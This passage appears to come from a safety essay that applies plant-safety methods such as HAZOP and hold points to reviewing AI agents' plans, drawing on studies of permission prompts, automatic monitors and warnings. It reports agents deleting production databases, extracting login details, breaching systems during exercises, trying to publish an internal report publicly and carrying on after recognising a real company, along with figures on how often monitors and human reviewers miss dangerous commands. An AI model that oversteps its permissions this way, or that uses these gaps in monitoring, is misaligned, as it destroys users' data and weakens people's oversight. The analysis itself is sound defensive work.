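The plan looks sensible, and someone reading it quickly would probably approve it. The table applies three guide words from procedural HAZOP to the plan: "skip", "out of sequence" and "other than".

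| Step | Guide word | Deviation | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read-only | Skip | Customers go on ordering during the copy. | Some new orders exist only in the old database. |
| 2. Copy | Other than | The agent copies in the wrong direction. | The empty database overwrites the customers' records. |
| 3. Check | Skip | Nobody notices that records are missing. | The shop finds out after the old database is gone. |
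| 3. Check | Other than | Both names lead to the new server, so the agent compares it with itself. | The check always passes. |
| 4. Connect | Skip | The website goes on using the old database. | Step 6 deletes the live one. |
| 4. Connect | Other than | The agent reconnects the website but not the billing program. | New payments go to the old database. |
| 5. Allow orders | Out of sequence | Customers order before the website has switched. | Their orders go to the old database only. |
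| 6. Delete | Out of sequence | The agent deletes before checking. | Nothing is left to repair a bad copy from. |
| 6. Delete | Other than | The agent deletes the new database. | All orders since the switch are lost. |

Eight of the nine deviations do permanent damage only at step 6, the deletion, so a hold point there protects against most of them. The ninth, copying in the wrong direction, destroys the records at step 2, before the hold point. Giving the agent an account that can read the old database but can't write to it prevents this.

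Step 3 begins with "check", so a team following Bridges and Marshall's advice would leave it out of the analysis. Leaving it out would be a mistake here, because every later step relies on the check and nobody would notice a false pass until the deletion.

The reviewer should confirm the starting state by checking the systems themselves rather than relying on their names, since a server called "test" may be serving customers. The reviewer can place a small order on the website and see which database it appears in, much as an operator traces a pipe back to its valve. Listing every program connected to the old server would reveal the billing program. Someone should restore the backup on a third machine and open a few records. The reviewer should also check on the server what the agent's account is allowed to do, because people often grant wide permissions for an earlier job and forget them.

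At the hold point before step 6, work stops until someone other than the agent has compared the two databases, the backup has passed its test, and no program has used the old database for a week. The shop can disconnect the old server before deleting anything. If a forgotten program breaks, staff can then reconnect the server without losing data. The account that did the copying should not have permission to delete anything, so that the old database stays in place if the hold point is forgotten.

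Like the deletion, step 5 is hard to reverse. Once customers are ordering again, the old database starts to go out of date. At 50 orders an hour, going back to it after two days would lose 2,400 orders. The shop therefore needs either another hold point before step 5 or a way to copy new orders back to the old server until the deletion.

None of this covers what the agent may do when a step fails. If the new server runs out of space during the copy, an agent might delete old backup files to make room. Nobody reviewed that deletion, and it removes the safeguard the rest of the plan relies on. The reviewer can limit approval to the six steps as written and require the agent to stop if it needs to do anything else.

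### What people catch when an agent asks permission

Many coding agents ask the user to approve a command before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 3% of requests to run a single action, but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. This suggests that people read plans more carefully than commands, although a user may reject a safe plan because they wanted the job done another way. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the rejected plans were dangerous, or how many dangerous plans people approved.

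In a controlled study of single commands, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers, working through a research vendor, do coding tasks in a purpose-built environment. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automatic check, which uses a model to judge each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

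The page also reports how often one caught what the other missed, from which the full breakdown follows.

| | Automatic check blocked | Automatic check allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the automatic check alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the automatic check blocked but 5% of those it let through, so the two checks are not independent and tended to miss the same commands. Willison also points out that a check that stops 89% of dangerous actions still lets 11% through.

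The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Even 17% is too low for a prompt to serve as a hold point. However, they were working on someone else's project and had nothing to lose, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make automatic checking the default.

The commands in the study were clearly dangerous from their text. A command to delete the old database is harder to judge, because it is correct on one server and disastrous on another, and neither a person nor a model can tell which from the text alone. Anthropic has begun to give its automatic check some of the missing facts. The check now determines whether the destination is public before the agent sends code elsewhere, and whether there is any unsaved work before the agent runs a command that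 could discard it.

Results from real use show the same pattern, but the evidence is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic checks. People choose which mode to use, and may choose differently for risky work. Because all of these sessions had been flagged, neither figure is a rate for ordinary tasks.

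Many users turn off permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent not to ask again about commands. At Bayer CropScience, some board operators were also used to bypassing the temperature interlock. A reviewer who relies on permission prompts should check the settings on the machine that will do the work.

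Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice is hard to reconcile with a 13.6% success rate if the review only involves answering a prompt. At the database hold point, the person has to supply the number of matching records and a list of connected programs, so clicking "approve" is not enough.

Wang and colleagues tested different messages to the agent. One was a warning, added after each tool result, that named the hazard and its consequence, for instance that the tests erase the production database. This reduced harm for all five models, and to 2% for one of them. Most of the harm remained when the message restated the rule or gave the fact without its consequence. With an unrelated note of the same length, harm stayed between 83% and 98%.

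A prohibition works only if whoever has to follow it can recognise the forbidden act. At Toledo, a simple prohibition on draining to the ground would have saved two lives, because an operator who opens a drain knows that liquid will come out. The restated rule against deletion failed because an agent running a test may have no sign that the test deletes anything, so the rule doesn't seem to apply. The warning works better because someone has already found the hazard, as a safety review is meant to do.

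In the same study, requiring the user's confirmation eliminated the harm, and so did tracking where data was going. But most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command, so confirmation may be less reliable than this result suggests. Changing the first harmful step removed the harm in only 118 of 208 sessions, so blocking one bad action may not be enough.

Another model can act as the reviewer, though it may reject too many sound plans. Wang and colleagues used models to check the rebuilt incidents before running them. In a trial, these reviewers and automatic tests together rejected all eight faulty versions, but also 11 of 18 sound ones. If a reviewer rejected agents' plans at the same rates and five in every 100 were faulty, it would reject about 63, and a person would have to find the five faulty plans among them. Eight faulty versions are also too few to show that the reviewer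 would catch nearly all faulty plans.

### How far the comparison with plants holds

A reviewer at Texas City could have consulted the records of 18 earlier startups. An agent's novel task has no such history, but people can often create one by copying the software system and running the task on the copy many times, which is rarely possible with a refinery unit.

A few rehearsals without harm are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Wang and colleagues calculate that after 15 harmless sessions, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 20%, and after 30 sessions about 11%. By the same formula, it would take around 380 harmless runs to bring the upper limit down to 1%. That many rehearsals would be impractical for a plant startup but may be affordable for an agent, since running a new model through the paper's whole set of rebuilt incidents cost between $0.54 and $47.

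The copy must also be separate from the real system. The security exercises at Anthropic and the program tests in the rebuilt Replit case were both a kind of rehearsal, and each did harm because it was connected to something real. The first check on a rehearsal should therefore be that it can't reach live data or the internet.

Backups are the other major advantage of software, but they had mixed results in these cases. Lemkin and Baude recovered everything, the owner of the database that Opus 5 destroyed recovered some of the data, and the television producers lost their edit. Backups don't help when an agent sends private information to the wrong place, or when it extracts login details from real systems, as Anthropic's models did.

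Software can also record every action, along with the agent's written reasoning. Full records make a later investigation much easier, but they prevent an accident only if a person or program reads them during the work. Records went unused at Texas City, and Anthropic's logs held evidence of the first breach for about three months before anyone looked.

That reading has to be fast. The crew at Toledo had 37 minutes, but in April 2026 an agent deleted a company's database in nine seconds, according to Tom's Hardware. A supervisor with authority to stop the work could not have reacted in time, so either the stop has to be automatic or the agent has to be unable to delete data.

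Agents also change their plans more readily than a plant crew does. Anthropic describes an agent at its own offices that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead, but the automatic check blocked it. At Torrance, managers took two days to adapt an old exception to new conditions, which left time for someone to object. An agent can make a comparable change between one command and the next, so a rule requiring a new review for every change of plan works only if the software enforces it.

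One member of a plant crew may notice what another has missed, but copies of the same model are more alike. All four of the Opus 4.7 runs that reached a real company continued after recognising that it was real. The two agents that reviewed each change to Bun were also copies of the model that wrote the change, but Sumner had the tests as well and read much of the code himself. When a task has no such tests, a reviewer from another company's model family, or a person who knows the system, is less likely than another copy to miss the same problems.

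The accidents at plants killed people, while the harm in these agent cases was to data, privacy and security. That difference may not last. One of the riskiest groups of tool calls in Anthropic's survey was for moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories. Anthropic can't tell whether those actions were real or simulated. If they were real, the agent was doing non-routine chemical work without a backup to restore or a copy of the laboratory to practise on.
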